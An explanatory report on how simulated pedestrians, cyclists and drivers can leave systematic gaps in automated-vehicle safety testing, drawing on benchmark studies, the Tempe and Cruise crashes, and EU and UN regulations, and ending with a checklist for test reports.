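A gap in the simulated population is systematic if running more tests doesn't close it. A simulator that has no wheelchair users, or whose drivers never look away from the road, will still have that gap after a million runs. Such gaps can arise because some people are missing from the data, the simulated drivers drive too well, real people act differently around a vehicle with no driver, or the vehicle's software and the simulated traffic were trained on the same recordings.

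A crash on a real road doesn't prove that any of these gaps exists, because the developer may have simulated the same situation and misread the result. Comparing simulated people with real ones gives better evidence, as does changing the simulated people and seeing whether the vehicle's result changes.

### People missing from the data

A benchmark's design often shows which people it leaves out. BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026, offers eight kinds of traffic, but they differ only in how the vehicles drive. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in all eight. They cannot react in nuPlan either, and *ReactSim-Bench* scores only the responses of vehicles. Scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether a cyclist would have braked for the planner's vehicle. This is a gap even if it has never led to a crash, although companies' private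 tests may not have it.

Broad labels hide smaller groups of people. Waymo's simulation challenge distinguishes only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so a tester cannot tell from the labels how many pedestrians were children. Average scores also hide failures involving these groups. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a test with 2,000 pedestrians will include about four wheelchair users, and a vehicle that fails with all four can still score 99.8%.

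Adding the right number of people from a missing group doesn't help if they move like everyone else. The Aalto pedestrian escapes danger by running at 3 metres per second or stepping back at 2, but someone in a wheelchair may be unable to do either. A police officer directing traffic is even harder to model because many simulators represent people only as moving objects, without images of them. In these simulators, the officer would be a pedestrian standing in the junction who gives no signals.

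Crashes add little to this evidence. The Santa Monica crash that the NTSB has been investigating involved a child, but that doesn't show that Waymo's simulations left out children.

### Drivers who never slip

*nuPlan-R* compared IDM traffic with learned, diffusion-based traffic while the same planner drove the tested vehicle. IDM cars never left the road, and they kept longer times to collision than real cars. They also collided with one another less than half as often as the recorded cars appeared to (0.17% against 0.40%). But they collided with the tested vehicle more often than the learned traffic did (2.33% against 1.45%), because they respond only to the car ahead.

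A single setting can stop learned driver models from making mistakes. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, used SMART to control the simulated cars in nuPlan. They always chose the most probable movement for each half-second, rather than drawing one at random, so that every run would be repeatable.

Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of drifting out of lane in each half-second. If the program draws each movement at random according to its probability, 26% of such drivers would drift at least once in a 15-second run, but none would if it always took the most probable movement. Testers can keep the random runs repeatable by storing the random seed, the number that determines all the draws.

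### The same planner in different traffic

These faults matter only if they change test results. Researchers check this by keeping the planner and the scenes fixed and replacing the traffic model. If the planner's score changes, at least one of the traffic models must be misrepresenting people, though researchers cannot tell which from this experiment.

Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners in 1,090 nuPlan scenes, first with IDM traffic and then with SMART. Twelve planners scored 2 to 8 points lower out of 100 with SMART, and one scored the same. The learned planners' scores fell most for time to collision, progress, comfort and the collisions they caused, all of which depend on how other people drive. Their scores for staying on the road and obeying speed limits changed much less.

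In lane changes and turns, IDM traffic was not always easier than SMART traffic, whose cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. Scores there fell less with SMART, or even rose, except for lane changes in dense traffic. In those scenes, the score of the planner from *CaRL* (2025), which had been the highest in the ordinary scenes, fell from 66 to 29, and two other planners' scores fell from 61 to 0. The *CaRL* planner had trained among IDM cars, so it may have learned to rely on the gaps they leave. However, there were only ten dense scenes, and Hagedorn and colleagues acknowledge that changing lanes was often impossible in them, in which case failing to do so is not evidence against a planner.

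#### Two learned models that disagree

*nuPlan-R* ran some of the same planners on the same hard nuPlan scenes, but used diffusion-based traffic instead of SMART. For the planners below, the two teams' scores with IDM traffic differ by at most 1.5 points, so their differences in the other columns come mainly from the learned traffic.

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
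| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 86 |

The rule-based planner beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by more than 8 in diffusion traffic. Both teams present their traffic model as more realistic than IDM, and a tester who used only one of the two would confidently choose the wrong planner if the other model were the accurate one.

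In the last row, the tested vehicle retraces the human driver's path, whatever the traffic does. That path suited the real traffic, so a high score suggests that the simulated traffic stayed close to the recording. In *nuPlan-R*, only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the tested one can react, and the rest replay their recorded movements. Planners that imitate recorded drivers may benefit because they face nearly the same traffic those drivers faced. The same pattern appears in ordinary scenes, where Diffusion Planner scores 90 with full replay and 83 with IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed scores 93 with both.

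nuPlan's scoring bias towards the recorded path may add to the effect. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* found that this bias penalizes planners that don't imitate people even with plain IDM traffic, and that testers can remove it without changing the simulator.

#### Cautious and aggressive drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues varied the traffic more widely. They chose 1,000 Waymo scenes with many conflicts, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. The table shows the scores of four planners. One of them follows PDM's rules and switches to a self-play network only when all 15 of PDM's candidate plans score zero.

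| Traffic | PDM | Self-play | SMART as planner | PDM plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 | 28.1 | 57.1 |
| Simple self-play | 29.2 | 59.5 | 33.8 | 74.0 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.8 | 62.9 |
| Log replay | 20.7 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 52.4 |
| Aggressive self-play | 20.8 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 53.2 |
| Cautious self-play | 8.4 | 40.1 | 10.0 | 39.1 |

Here, PDM keeps about a third of its IDM score when the traffic becomes cautious, compared with three-quarters in the random scenes described earlier. SMART, used as a planner, also collided much more often in cautious and IDM traffic, which the researchers attribute to it doing a poor job of modelling drivers who yield. A test with aggressive traffic alone would have missed the worst result for all four planners.

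However, the cautious cars don't drive much like humans. They end up 14 metres from the recorded cars on average, compared with under 4 metres for SMART's cars, and their realism score is 0.68, compared with SMART's 0.74. A planner that fails among them may have a real weakness, but the size of the drop does not predict how well it would drive on the road.

### Learning from the same recordings

If a planner and its simulated traffic learn from the same recordings, both can be wrong about people in the same way. Suppose drivers at a certain junction gave way in every recorded encounter, although one real driver in 50 does not. The planner learns to pull out, the simulated drivers learn to stop, and the simulation shows no crashes.

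The table above contains some evidence of this familiarity. SMART learned from Waymo's recordings, and it is the only planner that does best when the traffic replays Waymo's recordings. The other three do worse in replay than in IDM, SMART or simple self-play traffic. The same is true in the random scenes. The test scenes were not part of SMART's training data, but they came from the same collection. These results show that the source of the traffic can make a planner look better than it is, but not that the planner and the traffic share a dangerous blind spot.

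Hagedorn and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In ordinary scenes, planners trained purely by imitation lost 5.2 points on average when SMART replaced IDM, while the two rule-based planners lost 2.0. This happened even though SMART was trained on nuPlan recordings, which might have favoured planners that had learned from nuPlan. In hard scenes, the imitation-trained planners lost less than the rule-based ones, 2.8 points against 4.5. Neither study trained the traffic on separate recordings, so their results can't separate the effect of shared errors from that of better traffic.

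### When people know that nobody is driving

Most traffic models assume that people treat a driverless vehicle like any other. The nuPlan dataset, for instance, contains about 1,300 hours of driving by human experts, so it shows how people respond to a car with a driver. People may follow a driverless car more closely, keep away from it, or step out in front of it because they expect it to stop.

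Crash reports show some of the odd things people do, but not why they do them. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, besides the fatal one discussed below. According to the NTSB, other vehicles ran into them from behind in 25 cases and sideswiped them in eight. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary test vehicle. The software may have contributed to some of the rear-end crashes by braking in ways that surprised the drivers behind. The vehicles had an operator in the driver's seat, so other people may not have realised that software was driving.

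Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human-driven vehicles in the same areas. Per mile, the Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. Drivers may still behave more dangerously behind a driverless car, but any such effect was too small to outweigh whatever else protected the Waymo cars. For example, Waymo's smooth braking might have prevented half of the crashes in which other vehicles rear-ended its cars, while careless following might have added some back.

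Both sets of figures describe events on the road and don't measure how well a simulator represents them. Testers could measure the change in behaviour by running the same car with the same software along the same streets, with a visible driver on some days and an empty driver's seat on others. If 4% of pedestrians step out in front of the car when it has a visible driver and 6% when the seat is empty, about 1,900 encounters of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers could then adjust their pedestrian models to match.

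### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

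| Seconds before impact | The software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
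| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she was about 6 metres to the side of the impact point 4.2 seconds before the crash. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading into the SUV's path. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

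When the software finally detected the danger, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. It also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. Stopping from 20 metres per second within those limits took about 42 metres, so the SUV would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact.

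Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and while the SUV was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. A simulated operator who always watched the road would have hidden this weakness, whereas a more realistic one would have been looking down in about one emergency in three. The software warned her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, but drivers in experiments typically need about 2 seconds to take over urgently.

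#### Would a simulated jaywalker have exposed the fault?

The investigation found that the system failed on the road and that its design wrongly assumed people use crossings, but it did not establish what Uber had simulated. Engineers who make that assumption in a design may well repeat it in their test scenes, though this is only a guess.

Adding a jaywalker to the simulator might not have been enough. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software could predict a path for someone away from a crossing if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian. The software could therefore have passed the test in a simulator that supplied perfect labels. The test also needed a person whose label kept changing, which requires either simulated sensors or deliberate labelling errors.

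More driving also might not have helped. Uber's vehicles had already covered that route about 50,000 times. If ten people a day crossed there, each taking 10 seconds, and a car would meet anyone who was on the road during the last 5 seconds of its approach, the fleet would have met someone on about 0.17% of trips, or 87 times. If one in 100 of them was pushing a bicycle in the dark, the fleet would have met such a person about once.

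#### Two simulations after the crash

Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off during Uber's tests, would have responded. It varied the woman's walking speed and direction across 20 simulations, and the SUV avoided her in 17. But in every simulation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the SUV avoided her because its braking gave her time to get clear. The real woman looked towards the SUV about a second before it hit her. A more realistic set of simulations would include some in which she stops or steps back.

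Uber ran its newer software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the software recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This result depends much less on how she would have reacted, because the SUV could have stopped short of her from that distance by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. It shows that the new software handled this crash, which its developers already knew about.

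### The Cruise dragging, 2023

In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Teoh and colleagues note that it dragged her and probably injured her further. They count this crash and the one in Tempe as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

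Simulating this case requires a person who has already been hit, which BehaviorBench cannot represent. The simulator removes other road users when they collide, so the woman would have vanished after the first impact. Even if she had remained, the test would have ended before the dragging began, because a run ends as soon as the tested vehicle collides with anyone. This is a sensible way to save computing time in most planning research, but it leaves out everything a vehicle does after a crash.

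That gap is in one simulator and is not evidence about Cruise's own tests. The dragging, like the Tempe crash, was a failure on the road. Testers can cover such cases by letting some runs continue for a minute after contact, with people who are lying in the road, trapped or out of the sensors' view. The pass criterion must also require a car that has hit someone to stay still until it or a remote operator has established where that person is.

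### A procedure for finding gaps

#### Compare incidents with the scenario library

Testers can start with the incidents that companies report to NHTSA. For each incident, they record who was involved, what those people did and what happened afterwards, then look for a simulated scene with the same combination. Incidents without a match are candidates for new scenes.

Teoh and colleagues show how much work this takes. They reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents and classified the descriptions by hand, accepting a label when two of the three researchers agreed. They expect this to become unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. They also excluded 88 incidents away from public roads and 76 that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. A search for gaps should keep such cases because a library of road scenes is likely to lack them, though excluding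 them makes sense when calculating crash rates. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor contacts, so testers also need companies' own records.

The incidents can also indicate how much is still missing. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents

If 49 kinds of incident each appeared only once in a list of 977 incidents, about 5% of future incidents would be of kinds not yet on the list. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it is too low for a company about to enter a new city.

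In Tempe, watching the road would have been more useful than reviewing past incidents, which would have given no warning. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, and none of the fleet's 37 earlier incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. A count after the crash found 66 pedestrians in a day on a stretch with no pavement, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

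#### Swap the simulated people

Testers should then run the same version of the vehicle's software in several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* does this with log replay, IDM and SMART. Including the recorded human drive shows how far each kind of traffic departs from the recording. Testers also need to swap pedestrian models, because none of the traffic experiments above did.

Average scores can hide large changes. If 60 of 1,000 scenes go from pass to fail and another 60 go from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same, even though the traffic has changed the result in 120 scenes. Testers should therefore list the scenes whose result changed as well as compare averages.

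#### Hold out places and groups

To measure shared errors, testers can train one planner and one traffic model on recordings from city A, and another of each on recordings from city B, then try all four pairings in a third city. These scores are invented:

| | Traffic trained on A | Traffic trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on A | 80 | 72 |
| Planner trained on B | 74 | 78 |

Pairs trained on the same city average 79 and mixed pairs average 73, so sharing recordings raises the average by about 6 points. The comparison cannot detect errors common to both cities' recordings, such as too few wheelchair users.

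Holding out known groups of people helps testers judge how a vehicle will handle people whom nobody thought to include. Testers remove every scene with, say, people on scooters from the data used to develop the vehicle, test it on those scenes, and then repeat this for other groups. If the failure rate is typically 1% for included groups and 8% for held-out groups, the vehicle will probably also do badly with the people nobody thought of. Learned software needs retraining each time, so testers may be able to do this for only a few groups.

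#### Put real people in the simulator

The last step is to let people walk, cycle or drive in a simulator while the actual vehicle software responds to them. Testers should recruit people whom the recordings underrepresent, including wheelchair users and, with suitable safeguards, children. They can tell half the participants that the approaching car has a driver and the other half that it has none, to see whether this belief alone changes what people do. They then run the simulated people in the same scenes and compare their behaviour with that of the participants.

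Testers should give some participants a goal, such as reaching a bus stop across the road before the bus leaves, instead of instructions. These participants may do things that no programmer thought of, and testers can turn each of those into a new scene. If 100 people take part and nobody does anything new, up to about 3% of the people they represent might still do something new.

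## Deciding whether simulated results count as safety evidence

Suppose a developer tells a reviewer that its vehicle passed 98% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The reviewer first needs to know what claim this figure is meant to support. If the claim is that the vehicle responds well when other drivers cut in, the simulated drivers must cut in realistically. If the claim is that the vehicle crashes less often than human drivers do, the simulated drivers must also cut in as often as real ones. The reviewer should then ask which simulated people could have changed the result, and what evidence shows that they behave like real people in those scenes. Evidence that simulated drivers match ordinary motorway traffic, for example, does not show that a simulated child runs into the road realistically.

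Reviewers should also ask whether the developer chose the simulated people before or after seeing the results. Suppose a vehicle's true pass rate is 95%, and the error in each of five traffic models typically shifts the measured rate by 2 percentage points up or down. A developer who tries all five and reports the best result will overstate the pass rate by about 2.3 points on average, making the failure rate appear to be about 2.7% instead of 5%. Reviewers can prevent this by having developers commit to a traffic model and a pass criterion before the runs, or report the results from every model they tried.

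### Running the same scenes on a track

The most direct way to check a simulated test is to stage some of its scenes physically and compare the pass or fail results. Comparing the vehicles' paths is not enough. If the simulated vehicle stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian and the real one travels 40 centimetres further, the paths almost match, but the simulated vehicle passes and the real one hits the pedestrian.

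Matching verdicts can also mislead, because a simulator's errors can cancel out. Suppose the real vehicle starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 metres per second squared, while the simulated one starts after 0.8 seconds and slows at 9. From 50 km/h, the simulated vehicle needs about a metre more to stop, so the simulator looks slightly cautious. From 100 km/h, it needs about 4 metres less. Testers therefore need to compare when and how hard the vehicles brake, as well as which collisions occur.

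Fremont and colleagues compared simulated tests with track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used a simulator to select scenes in which an automated car met a pedestrian, then staged them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

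The remaining 6.7% matter most, because they are dangers that the simulator missed. At that rate, about 650 of the 9,800 passes in the opening example would be unsafe on a track. The real number could be much lower, since the researchers did not choose their scenes at random and most of the 9,800 may be easy. The percentages could also come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe tests, in which case one different result would have raised 93.3% to 100%. A tester would need to repeat about 300 randomly chosen simulated passes on a track, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail there.

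Even perfect agreement between the track and simulator results would be little evidence that the simulated pedestrian behaves realistically. The dummy on the track follows the same script as the pedestrian in the simulator, so the comparison checks the vehicle, its sensors and its brakes. If a real person would have stepped back, both tests get the pedestrian's behaviour wrong in the same way.

Testers need real people to check how simulated people behave. For example, volunteers could stand behind a barrier while the actual vehicle approaches, and press a button when they would start to cross. Testers could then compare their times with the simulated pedestrians' times. People can work directly with many slow, light robots, so robot testers can often compare real and simulated people over whole tasks, as the Overcooked experiments did.

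### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage with people. In 2021, before comparing its vehicle with NIEON, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler and simulated its vehicle in place of one of the original drivers. It ran 91 simulations because the vehicle could replace either driver in some crashes.

| Driver replaced by Waymo's vehicle | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little change |
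|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action began the conflict | 52 | 100% | – | – |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The 100% figure depends on few assumptions about other people, because a vehicle that stops at a red light will not start the crash that a driver caused by running the light. The figure shows that the vehicle would not have repeated 52 particular errors, but the vehicle might still make others.

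The 82% figure depends much more on what the other person does. A reconstruction, like a recording, shows only how that person moved in front of the original driver, who may have been speeding or slow to brake.

Suppose the original driver was travelling at 60 mph when another car turned across the road 5 seconds ahead. A vehicle travelling at 45 mph from the same starting point arrives 1.7 seconds later. If the turning car follows its original path, it may already have cleared the lane, and the simulation records an avoided crash. But if its driver sees the approaching vehicle and stops halfway across, that vehicle has to brake or swerve. A different driver might see the slower vehicle and wait before turning, avoiding any conflict. The reconstruction cannot show which of these would have happened.

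In every case with little change, another vehicle hit Waymo's from behind, as it had hit the original car. These outcomes depend on how the following driver reacts. Police reports also tend to leave out vehicles that were not involved, so a reconstruction may lack a car that would have run into Waymo's vehicle when it braked early.

The 82% is 32 of 39 simulations. If a different but equally plausible response from the other person turned three of those 32 into crashes, the figure would fall to 74%. Waymo cautioned that it had simulated a single version of each crash, based on police reports. The study is good evidence that avoiding speeding and other common errors would prevent many fatal crashes. A reviewer who wanted to rely on the exact percentage should ask for simulations of each crash with several plausible responses from the other person, and for the range of results.

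### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has been in force since 15 September 2022. It governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, or that park themselves. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), took effect on 24 March 2026. It adds requirements for automated parking but leaves the rules on simulation unchanged.

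Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Dummies may replace people in these tests if they look realistic to the vehicle's sensors. The dummies move in simple ways, such as crossing the lane at 5 km/h as a pedestrian or 15 km/h as a cyclist.

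Showing that a vehicle is safe through physical testing alone would take too long. EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a safety target. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for 1,500 vehicles that each run ten hours a day. The manufacturer may choose a different target if it can justify the choice. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms that the regulation sets no specific acceptance criterion. The guidance includes an appendix on the credibility of virtual tests, but following it is voluntary.

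#### Other road users in the regulation

The regulation contains some figures for how other people behave. When an automated vehicle turns across traffic that has right of way, it must leave enough time for an approaching driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, that driver needs 53 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.8 seconds at its original speed. A driver who takes a second longer to react needs another 14 metres.

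For cut-ins, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if time to collision exceeds a threshold. The published values match this formula:

threshold = closing speed ÷ (2 × braking) + 0.1 + (time to reach full braking ÷ 2)

For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, braking is 6 metres per second squared and takes 0.3 seconds to reach. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the threshold is 0.67 seconds, or a gap of 3.3 metres. The calculation assumes the other driver holds their speed. If they brake at 3 metres per second squared as they cut in, the automated vehicle needs nearly 7 metres. The physical tests must include cars that slow down as they cut in, but the regulation does not specify how hard those cars should brake.

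The regulation's rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle does little to reward cautious driving. The vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle that slows from 50 km/h to 30 before hitting the pedestrian therefore passes, while one that slows from 25 to 10 fails, even though its impact has only a ninth of the energy. The regulation separately requires "anticipatory behaviour" around hidden pedestrians, but specifies no speed for it.

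Manufacturers must also create scenarios beyond those listed, to cover reasonably foreseeable dangers. They must support their assumptions with evidence such as crash data and studies of realistic driving. The European Commission advises them not to limit critical scenarios to values already seen in databases. Their safety analysis must include foreseeable mistakes and misuse by other road users. These provisions give a reviewer grounds to ask about missing groups and careless behaviour, but they do not specify how many such scenarios are enough.

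#### Validation without a human threshold

The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are accurate enough for their purpose. It can do this by comparing simulated positions, speeds, time to collision or the start of braking with real data. The regulation mentions "road user interaction" only as an example of something to validate. It defines closed-loop tests and tests against recorded traffic, but doesn't specify when simulated people must react.

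It also sets no threshold for how closely simulated people must match real ones. The manufacturer chooses the required level of agreement and justifies it to the authority. This makes some sense, because a pedestrian model that is good enough for checking whether a vehicle stops at a crossing may be useless for estimating a crash rate. But it also lets a manufacturer set the required level at whatever its model already achieves.

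Other requirements are more useful to the reviewer. The manufacturer has to identify the settings that most affect the results, describe how much the outputs of random models vary, and be able to repeat a run exactly. Where possible, it should compare different modelling approaches to measure the uncertainty due to the choice of model. A reviewer can use this last provision to ask for the same test with a second, independently built set of simulated people. If the verdict changes in 5% of scenes, the manufacturer needs to explain those scenes or add a safety margin.

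The approval process continues after launch, when the manufacturer must show each year that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. This check would be much stronger if the manufacturer had published predictions from its simulation. For example, if it predicted 100 emergency stops in the fleet's first 10,000 hours and there were 250, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The reviewer would then know that the simulated traffic, or another part of the simulation, had been too easy.

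### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, dates the adoption of UN Regulation 185 to the session of 22–26 June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation is therefore not yet in force in early December 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object.

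The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct force in national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of it, or explain why it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027.

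Both texts centre on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring after launch. Virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also describe the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, including other road users. A reviewer can compare that description with the people in the simulator. If the vehicle will operate near a hospital, for instance, the simulator should include people who use wheelchairs or walk slowly.

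The rules also cover cars whose drivers must sometimes take back control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so simulating those drivers matters as well as simulating traffic.

The automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers can interpret this standard in different ways. A proposed clarification in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the standard a "general concept". It would have manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. The UK's proposal for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions both reference drivers and behaviour-based approaches. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the standard with results that are not comparable, for example if one tests against UN Regulation 157's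 driver models and the other against a set of driving rules.

The official descriptions of the two UN texts give no figure for how closely simulated people must match real ones. This fits the texts' general approach, which relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to a session report accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The guidance is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Experts at a separate UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones also left credibility levels and safety margins unresolved, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Until regulators settle these questions, reviewers will have to judge the simulated people case by case.

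### What a test report should disclose

A report that relies on simulated people should state:

- which model and version controlled each type of person, with its settings and random seeds;
- who could react to the system under test, how quickly, and who replayed a recording;
- where and when the developer collected the human data, and which groups of people are missing or rare;
- how the model compared with real people in situations like those tested, including how often both crashed, using data that did not help to build it;
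- how often people make mistakes or break rules in the simulation, and the evidence for those rates;
- which reference driver the developer used, at what speed it approached, and when it took control;
- how many simulated verdicts the developer checked physically, and how many simulated passes became failures;
- how many verdicts changed with a different model of the people, and which scenes those were;
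- which runs the developer discarded, and whether it chose the model and pass criterion before seeing the results.
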